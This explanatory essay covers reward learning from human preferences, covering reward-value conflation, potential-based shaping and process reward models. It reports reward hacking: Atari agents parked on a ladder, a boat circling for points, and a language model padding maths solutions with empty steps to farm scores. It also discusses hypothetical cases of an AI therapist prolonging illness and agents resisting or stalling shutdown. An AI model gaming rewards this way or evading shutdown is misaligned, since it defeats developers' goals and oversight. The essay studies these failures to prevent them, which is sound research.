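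The most direct test used dogs that learned from the feedback. Ho and colleagues assigned 180 people to six learning programs. Four tried to maximise reward, and two treated feedback as a comment on whether the last action was correct. All six learned to stay on the path. The two that treated feedback as a comment also consistently went into the house, but the other four walked around collecting rewards, and people didn't reduce those rewards in response. The task was not too hard for the programs, since all six learned it from a simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house and punished mistakes.

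The feedback worked well as communication, but treating approval of a step as a reward to collect caused problems. There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to fitted reward functions. First, people were instructed to keep the dog on the path, so staying there was partly an end in itself, although walking in circles was not part of the instructions. Second, people responded to single steps, whereas in reward learning they usually compare clips.

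### Mistaking advantage for reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied comparisons of clips, assuming that people judge how well an agent acts. They had previously found that this assumption predicts human choices between clips better than the assumption that people compare the sum of rewards.

An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action available, and it measures how well the agent acts. In the original version of the room, picking up the key was worth 0.9 from the start and waiting was worth 0.81, so their advantages are 0 and −0.09. Once the agent has the key, the advantage of opening the chest is 0 and that of waiting is −0.1.

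This account resembles the bootstrapped-return account, but the two can disagree about clips that start in different states. Suppose one clip shows the agent picking up the key, and another shows it holding the key and waiting. Both clips end with the key in hand and neither contains any reward, so a judge who goes by the bootstrapped return has no preference, while one who goes by the quality of the action prefers the first clip. If two clips start in the same state and nothing happens by chance, the two accounts predict the same choice.

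If people judge by advantage, fitting the standard formula to their choices gives an estimate of the advantage, which developers then use as though it were the reward. This is harmless if the estimate is exact. The best action in every state gets 0 and any other action gets less, so an agent maximises its total by always taking the best action, and it gains nothing by holding on to the key. Knox and colleagues point out that using the advantage as the reward amounts to potential-based shaping with the value function as the score, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

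Reward estimates learned from people's choices between clips of equal length can all be too high or too low by the same amount, because adding the same number to every step doesn't change the comparison. Suppose the estimates in the room are all 0.2 too high. Opening the chest earns 0.2 once and ends the episode, while holding the key and waiting earns 0.1 at every step, so the agent never opens the chest. If the estimates were all too low, an agent would try to end the episode as soon as it could, even in a task where it should keep going.

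Knox and colleagues tested this with artificial judges that chose by advantage. In 30 randomly generated grids with clips of three steps, agents that treated the fitted function as a reward did poorly if the clips never continued past the end of an episode. Adding clips that continued past the end, where there was nothing more to gain or lose, gave the fit a fixed point for comparison. This brought the score of the best action in each state closer to 0, and the agents did much better.

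They also ran 1,080 tests on 90 smaller grids, comparing agents that used the fitted function as a reward with agents that simply took the action with the highest score. The results differed in only 75 tests, and in 73 of those the direction of the difference was predictable from whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop. Marklund and colleagues summarise this work as showing that agents do badly when the advantage is only approximate. Knox and colleagues themselves conclude, more mildly, that the mistake is "not particularly harmful" once the clips continue past the end, although the fit often still has some bias towards ending or not ending. Agents in 100 grids also learned faster from the fitted function than from the true reward.

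How dangerous the fitted reward function is depends on what people's choices between clips reflect. If the choices reflect the value of the state in which a clip ends, the function rewards the agent for being in a useful position, and the agent can collect that reward repeatedly. If they reflect the quality of the actions, the function mostly penalises the agent for wasting time.

### Ratings of chatbot replies

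Developers use the same formula to fine-tune language models. A person compares two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Knox and colleagues treat the conversation so far as the state and the whole reply as a single action. The two replies are then two single steps from the same state, as in Theorem 2.

According to Knox and colleagues, the methods behind ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Llama 2 then train the model as though each reply were a separate task with no future. They regard this as an unexplained choice for a system that holds conversations, but it makes sense if the scores are advantages. In that case, a model that picks the best-scoring reply each time does what the judges think will turn out best. Knox and colleagues are reinterpreting existing methods, and they ran no experiment on a language model.

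The same reasoning suggests that scores mixing reward and value are riskier to use for long tasks than for single replies. Suppose people rate a clarifying question highly because it will lead to a better answer. If training considers each reply alone, the question gets credit once for the answer it is likely to lead to, but if training adds up scores over a whole conversation, the better answer is counted twice, in the question's score and in its own. A model might then score higher by asking ten questions than by asking one and answering.

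### Fitting reward and value together

Marklund and Van Roy's proposed fix is to replace the sum of rewards in the logistic formula with the bootstrapped return. The program then fits both a reward function and a value function to the same choices, and the agent trains only on the reward.

Reward and value can be separated because reward is added up over the whole clip, while value is counted only at the end state. Suppose one clip shows the agent waiting at the start and then picking up the key, and another shows it holding the key throughout. Both clips end in the same state, so the end-state values cancel. A judge who follows the model and cares only about the chest will have no preference between them, which shows that holding the key has no reward of its own.

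Some data can't be repaired in this way. If two single steps begin in the same state, the reward of that state cancels and only the values of the end states remain. The comparisons in Theorem 2 therefore contain no information about reward, and a program that fitted both functions to them couldn't learn the reward. Pairs of replies to one prompt have a similar problem, since each reply leads to its own continuation and a judge's choice doesn't show how much of the chosen reply's appeal comes from that continuation.

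Marklund and Van Roy prove that the repair works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function captures how the person ranks complete futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They must imagine these futures consistently, with the clip affecting them only temporarily. Any pair of functions that fits all the person's choices then includes a reward function that ranks futures as the person does. The person's beliefs about the world can be wrong, because those errors end up in the value function.

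A test of the repair used two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One understood the grid. The other believed the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on every corner. The two made different choices between short clips, but the program recovered the same reward function from both.

The program needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. That is a lot for a problem with only 25 states and 50 numbers to learn. Learning was slower when the simulated person's values were larger relative to the rewards. It was faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same state, so asking people about such pairs may be an easy improvement where developers can arrange it.

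Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens if people don't choose the way the fitting method assumes. The table shows whether each method recovers a reward function that matches the person's goals, given unlimited data and an agent that knows how its world works.

| What people's choices follow | Fit rewards only | Fit advantages | Fit reward and value together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards in the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
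| Rewards plus value of the last state | No | No | Yes |
| Quality of actions, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of actions, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |

Fitting both functions is never worse than the alternatives here, but the last row shows a serious limitation. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around, and who judges actions by their quality, will rate stepping left at the left-hand edge as excellent wherever it appears in a clip. The fit then treats that step as a reward, and the robot walks into the wall. The evidence from Ho and Knox suggests that people often judge actions by their quality, and people are most likely to have mistaken beliefs about complex tasks, where developers most want AI's help.

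Van Roy raises another difficulty. A person may keep track of different things from the agent, so the program has to work out what the person is assigning rewards to as well as how large the rewards are. Marklund and colleagues accept that separating means from ends perfectly may be too hard, but their example of a slight mixture shows that even a few means left among the ends could matter.

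## How a small reward for a means can reverse the best behaviour

The harm done by rewarding a means depends largely on how often the agent can collect the reward. In a room with only a key and a chest, the designer's 0.9 reward for fetching the key did no harm, because the agent could fetch the key only once before the episode ended. In the example from Marklund and colleagues, the agent cycles through the same three states without end and can stay at the means indefinitely. A small reward for the means can then make the worst policy score best.

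### Three states

The agent begins in what Marklund and colleagues call the common state, which gives a reward of 0. It can stay or try to move on, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε, so leaving takes 1/ε steps on average. It then reaches the instrumental state, which gives −1 for each step there. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. This is roughly like a salesperson who waits weeks for a client, spends a day on the pitch unpaid, and then earns a commission.

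Since the task never ends, Marklund and colleagues compare policies by their average reward per step. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends about 15 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one at the terminal goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 about every 17 steps, and its average of about 1.12 is the highest any policy can achieve. An agent that never leaves the common state averages 0, and one that stays in the instrumental state averages −1, the lowest possible.

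Suppose the proxy reward is correct except that it gives x for each step in the instrumental state. Parking there averages x per step, while going round averages (x + 20)/17, so parking scores higher once x is above 1.25, a sixteenth of the reward for the terminal goal. About 15 of the 17 steps in each loop earn nothing, so a small reward collected on every step can add up to more than the loop earns.

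Marklund and colleagues use M/20 as their example of a small reward. With these numbers this is 1, which is not quite enough to reverse the best behaviour. It is enough if the common state lasts more than 19 steps on average.

### The degree of conflation

The x in that calculation was arbitrary. Marklund and colleagues are interested in proxies that go wrong in a particular direction, towards the value function, as proxies learned from people's comparisons tend to. By their definition, a proxy conflates reward and value if there are numbers c, k and β such that, in every state,

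c × proxy + k = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Here c must be positive and β must be above 0 and at most 1. β is the degree of conflation. The definition allows for c and k because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change which policy has the highest average. (Adding a constant did change the agent's behaviour in the room with the chest, but only because the agent could choose whether to end the episode.)

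Value also needs a slightly different definition here, since undiscounted rewards in an endless task can add up without limit. Marklund and colleagues use relative value, which counts only how far the rewards from a state onwards exceed or fall short of the best policy's average:

V(state) = reward − average + V(next state)

Only differences between these values matter, so we can set the common state's value to 0. The terminal goal then has a value of 20 − 1.12 + 0 = 18.88, and the instrumental state has a value of −1 − 1.12 + 18.88 = 16.76. The instrumental state has the lowest reward but correctly has nearly the highest value, because it is one step away from a reward of 20.

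Mixing reward and value gives these proxy rewards:

- common state: 0
- instrumental state: −1 × (1 − β) + 16.76β = −1 + 17.76β
- terminal goal: 20 × (1 − β) + 18.88β = 20 − 1.12β

Going round earns the last two once every 17 steps, while parking earns the middle one at every step. Parking therefore scores higher when 16 times the proxy reward for the instrumental state is more than the proxy reward for the terminal goal:

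16 × (−1 + 17.76β) > 20 − 1.12β

This simplifies to roughly 285β > 36, or β > 0.126.

| β | Proxy reward, instrumental state | Proxy reward, terminal goal | Proxy average, going round | Proxy average, parked | True average of the policy that scores best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | −0.11 | 19.94 | 1.17 | −0.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
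| 0.15 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The last column has no intermediate values. A policy's average depends only on the share of time it spends in each state, and the shares that the agent can achieve form a triangle whose corners are waiting in the common state, parking and going round. For any reward function, one of the corners has the highest average, so as β rises the best policy jumps from one corner to another. The triangle is also very flat, because no policy can spend more than 1/17 of its time at the terminal goal, so a small change in the rewards is enough to change which corner is best. A developer who tested an agent trained with β at 0.10 would see perfect behaviour and no sign that the threshold was close.

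The threshold can be much lower. Let M be 1,000 and ε be 0.001. A round now takes 1,002 steps and earns 999, an average of 0.997 per step. The terminal goal is worth 1,000 − 0.997 = 999.003 and the instrumental state 999.003 − 1.997 = 997.006. The proxy gives −1 + 998.006β for the instrumental state and 1,000 − 0.997β for the terminal goal. Parking wins when 1,001 times the proxy's value for the instrumental state exceeds its value for the terminal goal, which simplifies to roughly 999,005β > 2,001. The threshold is therefore about 0.002. When M is large and ε is small, the threshold is approximately ε + 1/M.

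The error is "slight" relative to the scale of value, which is much larger than the reward for a typical step. Mixing in 0.2% of the value function raises the proxy reward for the instrumental state from −1 to about +1, reversing its sign. But an error of 2 is small on a scale that runs up to 1,000, and someone checking the reward function by eye could easily miss it.

### What the theorems cover

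Theorem 1 in Marklund and colleagues shows that this can happen with any degree of conflation above zero. For any minimum degree of conflation β > 0, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β², so a β of 0.01 would require an M above 90,000. These bounds are far from tight, since an M of 160 already makes the agent park when ε is 1/300.

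Theorem 3 covers a proxy fitted to comparisons of single steps, which is the value function itself (β = 1). It shows that maximising this proxy also gives an average of −1 whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 when ε is 1/15.

One might expect a reward for means to be harmless or even useful, since it should encourage the agent to do the task the way a person would. Marklund and colleagues mention this view and offer their example as a refutation. But the example refutes it only for certain environments, and they name two properties that seem to be responsible:

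- There are states with a high reward that the agent can't visit often.
- There are states with a high value that the agent can visit often, but whose reward is well below average.

Changing the example shows how much each property contributes. If the common state lasts only two steps on average, the agent can get back to the terminal goal quickly. With M still at 20, the threshold then rises from 0.126 to 0.63, and only a very distorted proxy makes the agent park. If the agent can't stay in the instrumental state, it goes round the cycle whatever β is, because it collects the extra reward once per round and its only alternative is to wait and earn nothing. If the true reward in the instrumental state is +1 instead of −1, an agent that parks there still mistakes the means for the end, but it loses little, averaging 1 when the best policy averages 1.24.

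Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for their three-state example and leave a general theorem about environments with the two properties to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real settings, because a reward function learned from people is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, even if anticipated reward strongly influences it. They believe weaker conditions would be enough to cause the problem, but they don't specify them.

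The theorem also assumes that the agent weights all future steps equally, but most agents discount. Discounting gives some protection, because the terminal goal is only one step away from the instrumental state, while the reward for parking there arrives a little at a time. With the same proxy and a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the threshold for M = 20 rises from 0.126 to about 0.22. With a factor of 0.99 it rises only to about 0.14, so discounting gives almost no protection to the far-sighted agents that developers need for long tasks.

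### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

The closest thing to a real example is in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), where Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. A reward model learned from comparisons between clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each, and the agent learned to maximise the reward it predicted. Normally the agent and reward model trained together, with new comparisons arriving throughout. In a further experiment, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

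In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals, even though training with a finished reward model should have been easier. As their training went on, the predicted reward rose while the actual score fell sharply.

The agent that stayed at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge was one of these. Marklund and colleagues point out that, in a video of this agent, the predicted reward is high while it moves up the ladder, which suggests that the model had mixed reward with value. Both of their conditions seem to hold. The top of the ladder is easy to stay on and earns no points. They say that the key can't be collected again because the game ends when the level is complete. This is a little too strong, since Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from the agent and ran the games back to back. The agent could get the key again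 in a later game, but only after a long delay, which makes the case more like the three-state example.

It is less clear how the ladder got its reward. Van Roy describes the case as one where people compared the clips, and credits it to Christiano and colleagues. But the video comes from Ibarz and colleagues, and most of their experiments used an artificial judge that chose whichever clip earned more points. The frozen model probably came from such a run, because it was the best of several and each game had only one run with human judges. An artificial judge like this ignores points that might come later, so it rates two clips without points equally, even if one ends closer to the key.

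Ibarz and colleagues instead explain this by timing. A comparison shows which clip contained the points but not when they came, so the model may give some of the credit to the moments just before. They say that agents exploited such imprecisely timed rewards. Some of their runs also included automatic comparisons that always ranked a clip of an expert player above a clip of the agent from the start of training, when it had only learned to imitate the expert. These would favour anything that the expert passes through on the way to a goal and the imitator doesn't reach. In both cases, a means could get its own reward without anyone having judged it valuable. The ladder is therefore good evidence of how an agent responds to a reward for a means, but weak evidence that such rewards come from human foresight.

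The Private Eye agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and collected predicted reward for it. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues consider the walking similar to the ladder but treat the misses separately, as a sign that the model rewarded almost catching the suspect. That seems right, because a near miss looks like a catch but doesn't lead to one.

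### When people did the judging

The runs with human judges, which Marklund and colleagues don't discuss in detail, may be better evidence. Ibarz and colleagues told the judges, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but the judges tried to guide the agent anyway. In Montezuma's Revenge, staying alive is useful only because it lets the player go on to collect things, and the game takes no points away for dying. The judges still marked down clips in which the player died, and the agent became passive.

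In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Hitting the ball is a means of winning the point, but under the resulting reward model the agent could sometimes gain by giving up the point, dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart.

Ibarz and colleagues also found that judges preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This preference created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in unproductive, repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

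Ibarz and colleagues think this kind of implicit guidance from human judges probably helped in Beamrider, where agents trained by people did better than those trained by the artificial judge. The two groups did about equally well in most games, but agents trained by people did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge came from labelling mistakes. The human judges mislabelled 5 to 10% of pairs, and scores in that game fell substantially when Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to the artificial judge's answers.

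Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. If the model keeps receiving new comparisons, a judge can mark down the agent that sits on the ladder, which corrects the model. This works as long as the judge stops approving of the means once the agent does nothing else. The artificial judge would stop, because it only counts points. But many of the people who trained Ho and colleagues' virtual dogs kept rewarding steps along the path even after a week of perfect performance.

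### The bicycle and the boat

Designers have also written rewards for means into reward functions by hand. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent got a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from the paper quoted in University of Toronto lecture slides. Marklund and colleagues say instead that it circled the goal.

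The slides turn this into a small puzzle in which every step has a reward of -1, reaching the goal adds 100 and each step in the right direction adds 3. A step forward then gives a net reward of 2 and a step back gives -1, so each round trip adds 1, and repeating it increases the total reward without limit.

The bicycle example meets the condition about means, since the agent could make the same progress repeatedly. But the reward depended on the bicycle's direction of movement rather than its position, so it wasn't formally a mixture of reward and value, and the agent had no single state where it could stay and collect reward. The error was to reward progress toward the goal without penalizing movement away from it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced several well-known failures of this type to extra rewards that aren't potential-based,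 a form described in the next section.

The boat-racing agent is the most famous case, but it fits the theory least well. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course, though most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing its laps to hit each of three targets as it reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

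Again the means was easier to repeat than the end. But this reward function gave nothing for finishing, so it was more than slightly wrong. It was closer to the bonus for fixing bugs that led to a supply of easy bugs. Hitting targets was also only loosely a means, because a boat could finish without hitting any. DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for targets as a shaping reward (an extra reward for steps towards a goal) that changed the best policy. That describes the effect fairly, but OpenAI hadn't added the reward to help the agent learn. It had used the game's own score and assumed that the score would match the aim of the race.

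In all of these games, agents settled into a repeatable source of reward and neglected the end goal. None of the games tests Theorem 1's claim that a tiny degree of conflation is enough, because nobody measured how much of the value function their rewards contained. An experimenter could test it fairly easily in a simple game by adding a known share of the value function to the true reward and increasing that share until the agent's behaviour changed.

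### A therapist and an off switch

Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical cases from outside games. In one, a company trains an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks over and over. A common treatment exposes patients to their triggers and asks them to resist the compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. The company learns a reward function from choices between transcripts of professional therapists' sessions. This function would probably reward getting a patient to resist for a minute, because in the transcripts that is a step towards recovery. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the AI could earn the most reward by asking for one-minute exercises for ever.

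Marklund and colleagues expect any well-meaning provider to notice this and fix it, but they worry that another means would then take its place and need another fix. The example also requires an AI trained on reward added up over months of sessions with the same patient. If training scored each reply separately, as the methods behind several well-known chatbots do, the AI would gain nothing by keeping the patient ill.

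For the other case, suppose people want an agent to shut itself down. Steps towards shutdown are then valuable, so a proxy that conflates reward and value gives some reward for each of them. The agent can't earn any more reward once it has shut down, so it might keep approaching shutdown without completing it.

This differs from the usual argument, in which an agent avoids shutdown because it has some other task to finish. Here the proxy rewards approaching shutdown, and staying on is a means of doing more of that. Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, which doesn't seem quite accurate. Unlike an agent that valued its survival, this one would readily start the shutdown procedure and keep finding reasons to start it again, perhaps to save its work once more. The language models in the shutdown experiments mostly said that they were protecting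 their task or doubted that the order was real, and none was reported to keep returning to the first steps of shutting down.

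## How to reward progress without making the means an end

In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers not to use reward to tell an agent how to reach its goal. Marklund and colleagues quote this advice, but also explain that designers ignore it because rewards for intermediate steps speed up learning.

An agent that gets a reward only at the end learns almost nothing until it happens to reach the end. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained ten agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid, past a line of lava with a single gap. The agents saw only the squares near them and got a reward only at the goal. After three million steps, they reached the goal in 76% of test episodes on average, though one agent almost never did. By then they rarely died in the lava, and most failures were timeouts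 in which the agent hadn't found the gap.

An extra reward for getting closer would show the agents where to go, but agents in other games have learned to collect this kind of reward forever.

### Paying for the change in a score

Suppose the designer gives every state a score, Φ, which researchers call its potential. Ng and colleagues proved that a designer can add the following reward to every step without changing which policy is best:

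extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Leaving discounting aside, the agent receives a state's score when it arrives and gives it back when it leaves. If it moves from A through B and C to D, its extra reward is

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(D) − Φ(C)) = Φ(D) − Φ(A)

This is a telescoping sum, because the scores in the middle cancel. If the agent goes round a loop, so that D is the same state as A, the total is 0 however long the loop is.

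Discounting doesn't spoil the cancellation. The γ in the formula shrinks each arriving score by exactly as much as the next step's discount shrinks the amount given back. After T steps the total is

γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the task goes on forever, the first term shrinks to 0, and if the episode ends in a state with a score of 0, the first term is 0. Either way, the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent did. Subtracting the same number from every policy's total reward can't change which policy has the highest total. This holds for any Φ, including a badly mistaken one.

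Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, any other kind of extra reward for moving between states can change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the mistake that made the bicycle circle, using the lava grid and an easier grid with a wall instead of lava. Their agents earned reward for every step that shortened the straight-line distance to the goal and lost nothing for steps that lengthened it. An agent could step back and forth between two squares and earn about as much discounted reward as by going to the goal. None of the 20 agents learned either task. When the reward used the same distances in Ng and colleagues' form, agents reached the goal in 97% of tests in the easier grid and 61% in the lava grid.

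### Using the true values as the score

In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, the value function was the worst possible proxy, and it made the agent stay at the means. The same function is harmless, and even ideal, when used as a potential.

Take the values from the room with the key and the chest as Φ (0.9 for the start, 1 for holding the key, 0 for the open chest). With a discount of 0.9, the rewards are:

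| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Open the chest | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Wait while holding the key | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |

The totals are the advantages that Knox and colleagues described. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because it can tell from the next reward whether it is making a mistake.

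The designer's reward of 0.9 for fetching the key made the agent pass up a coin worth 1.35 from the start. The potential subtracts 0.9 in total from each route. Fetching the key and opening the chest is then worth 0 and going for the coin is worth 0.45, so the agent goes for the coin.

The three-state example is a harder test because the agent can stay at the means. With the numbers used earlier and no discount, the values are 0 for the common state, 16.76 for the instrumental state and 18.88 for the terminal goal. The averages per step are:

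| Reward function | Staying at the means | Going round |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 1.12 |
| True reward plus the value of the current state | 15.76 | 3.21 |
| True reward plus the change in value | −1 | 1.12 |

An agent that stays put sees no change in value, so it still loses 1 per step. An agent that goes round the loop gains 16.76 on reaching the instrumental state and 2.12 on reaching the goal, then loses the total of 18.88 on completing the loop. Rewarding the change in value also makes the task easier to learn, because moving on now brings an expected reward of 1.12 in each of the three states, while staying in the instrumental state immediately brings −1.

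A designer rarely knows the true values, since finding them amounts to solving the task, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them. If the designer gave the instrumental state a potential of 1,000, staying there would still average −1.

Adding a change in potential preserves the best policy for the original reward, even when that reward is faulty. If a reward function learned from people's choices already mixes means with ends, the method won't correct it. The method helps a designer who knows which reward is the end and wants to add guidance about the means.

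### Episode endings

The proof requires the last state of an episode to have a score of 0. Otherwise, an agent can keep part of the extra reward.

Suppose a room has four keys and two chests, and there is no discounting. Opening a chest gives a reward of 1 and breaks the key used. Φ is the number of keys the agent holds. An agent that takes all four keys and opens both chests gets 2 from the chests, gains 4 for the keys and loses 2 when two of them break, for a total of 4. An agent that takes all four keys and opens nothing also gets 4, so it has no reason to open a chest. If the designer sets Φ to 0 at the end, whatever the agent is holding, the last step subtracts the reward for the leftover keys. The totals become 2 and 0, which match the rewards from the chests alone.

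Some designers break this rule on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) lets end states keep their scores, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed. Time limits cause a milder problem. They can stop an episode in a state with any score, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that only about 4% of that score remains with a discount of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps.

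### Scores that change during training

If a designer uses the agent's own critic as Φ because its estimates improve with training, changes in those estimates can give the agent unearned reward. Suppose the critic's score for holding the key drops from 5 to 1 while the agent is holding it. The agent received 5 on reaching that state and gives back only 1 on leaving it, so it keeps the other 4.

The remedy is that when the agent leaves a state, it loses the score that state had when it arrived. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this restores the guarantee, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on their result to keep improving its potential function throughout training. Keeping track of the earlier score is harder in modern systems. Bahrpeyma points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*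 (2026) that many of them store experience and reuse it later, when the score may have changed.

Mistakes in rewarding progress are easy to miss. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a changing potential, but other researchers showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the best policy. They proposed gradually shrinking the extra reward to zero by the end of training.

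### The best policy may not be the one the agent learns

Ng and colleagues' theorem establishes which policy is best but doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why. For several common learning methods, adding the extra reward leads to the same updates as starting the agent with estimates raised by the potential, Φ. A potential that overrates keys is therefore like a critic that starts training with too high a score for keys and has to unlearn it.

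Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials in the lava grid, the straight-line distance to the goal and the walking distance around obstacles. Both preserve the best policy. Agents reached the goal in 76% of tests with no extra reward, 93% with walking distance and 61% with straight-line distance, although the learning curves for straight-line distance and no extra reward didn't differ reliably.

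The straight-line potential also caused more deaths. Its score rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava also scores 0 because of the rule about endings. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore brings an extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward brings about 0.12. Over a whole episode the extra rewards cancel, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that yet. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23% without extra rewards.

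Some agents got stuck in loops even with a correct potential. In the easier grid, with a narrower view, three of the ten agents trained on walking distance never learned the task, while all ten trained without extra reward learned it. The cause is unknown. One possible explanation was that standing still brings a small positive reward each step when the discount is 0.99 and the scores are negative (−0.99 + 1 = 0.01 at the starting distance). But two of ten agents still failed when Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised all the non-final scores by 1, which gave standing still a small penalty instead.

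### Scoring each step of a solution

Language models that learn to solve maths problems also get their reward late. A solution may have dozens of steps, but checking the final answer gives only one score for all of them. Some developers therefore use a process reward model, a network that scores each step.

One kind of process reward model learns from human labels of whether each step is correct. Such labels are expensive, so some developers instead estimate how likely a partial solution is to lead to a correct answer. They have a language model finish the solution several times and count how often the answer is right. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this score is similar to a value function. Adding up the scores over the steps therefore treats value as reward, as rewarding the level of V did in the three-state example.

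Suppose a half-finished solution has a 60% chance of ending correctly. Each time the model restates its last step in other words, the sum of the scores goes up by 0.6 but the chance stays at 60%, and the model can do this any number of times.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw a small model learn to do something similar. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, rewarding it for correct answers and for the sum of its process scores. The scorer was trained to label a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. The model's solutions filled up with short, empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote five steps that scored above 0.9, then added lines such as "Step nothing", which scored 0.13, for a total of 146.42.

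Part of the problem was that the scorer gave positive scores to nonsense. But a scorer that estimated the chance of success perfectly might have made the problem worse. Once a solution contains the right answer, adding an empty step leaves the chance of success close to 1, so a perfect scorer would have given that step nearly 1 instead of 0.13.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero, so bad steps are penalised but good steps add no reward. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score.

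| Reward in training | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus summed process scores (after the first pass through the data) | 11.2% |
| Plus clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus clipping and Delta | 31.4% |

The remedies stopped the damage, but adding process scores then improved results by less than one point over rewarding correct answers alone. Delta subtracts scores in the opposite order from potential-based shaping, and its rewards add up to the first step's score. Extra steps therefore add nothing to the total, but the model can still gain by opening with a step that scores highly. This gain is limited because a score can't exceed 1, and Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5.

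Developers still see this behaviour. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. Its remedy is to deduct 0.3 when a solution goes in circles without reaching the right answer.

A reward that the model can collect only once is less open to abuse. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model got a reward of 3 for writing at least three lines of reasoning and ended up writing about six on average. Correct solutions were longer than incorrect ones and contained more arithmetic, which suggests the extra lines weren't simply padding. However, the 0.9 for fetching the key was also a one-time bonus, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such bonuses can still change which behaviour is best.

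### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues propose rewarding each step by the chance of success after it minus the chance before it. A step that only restates the problem then gets a reward of about 0.

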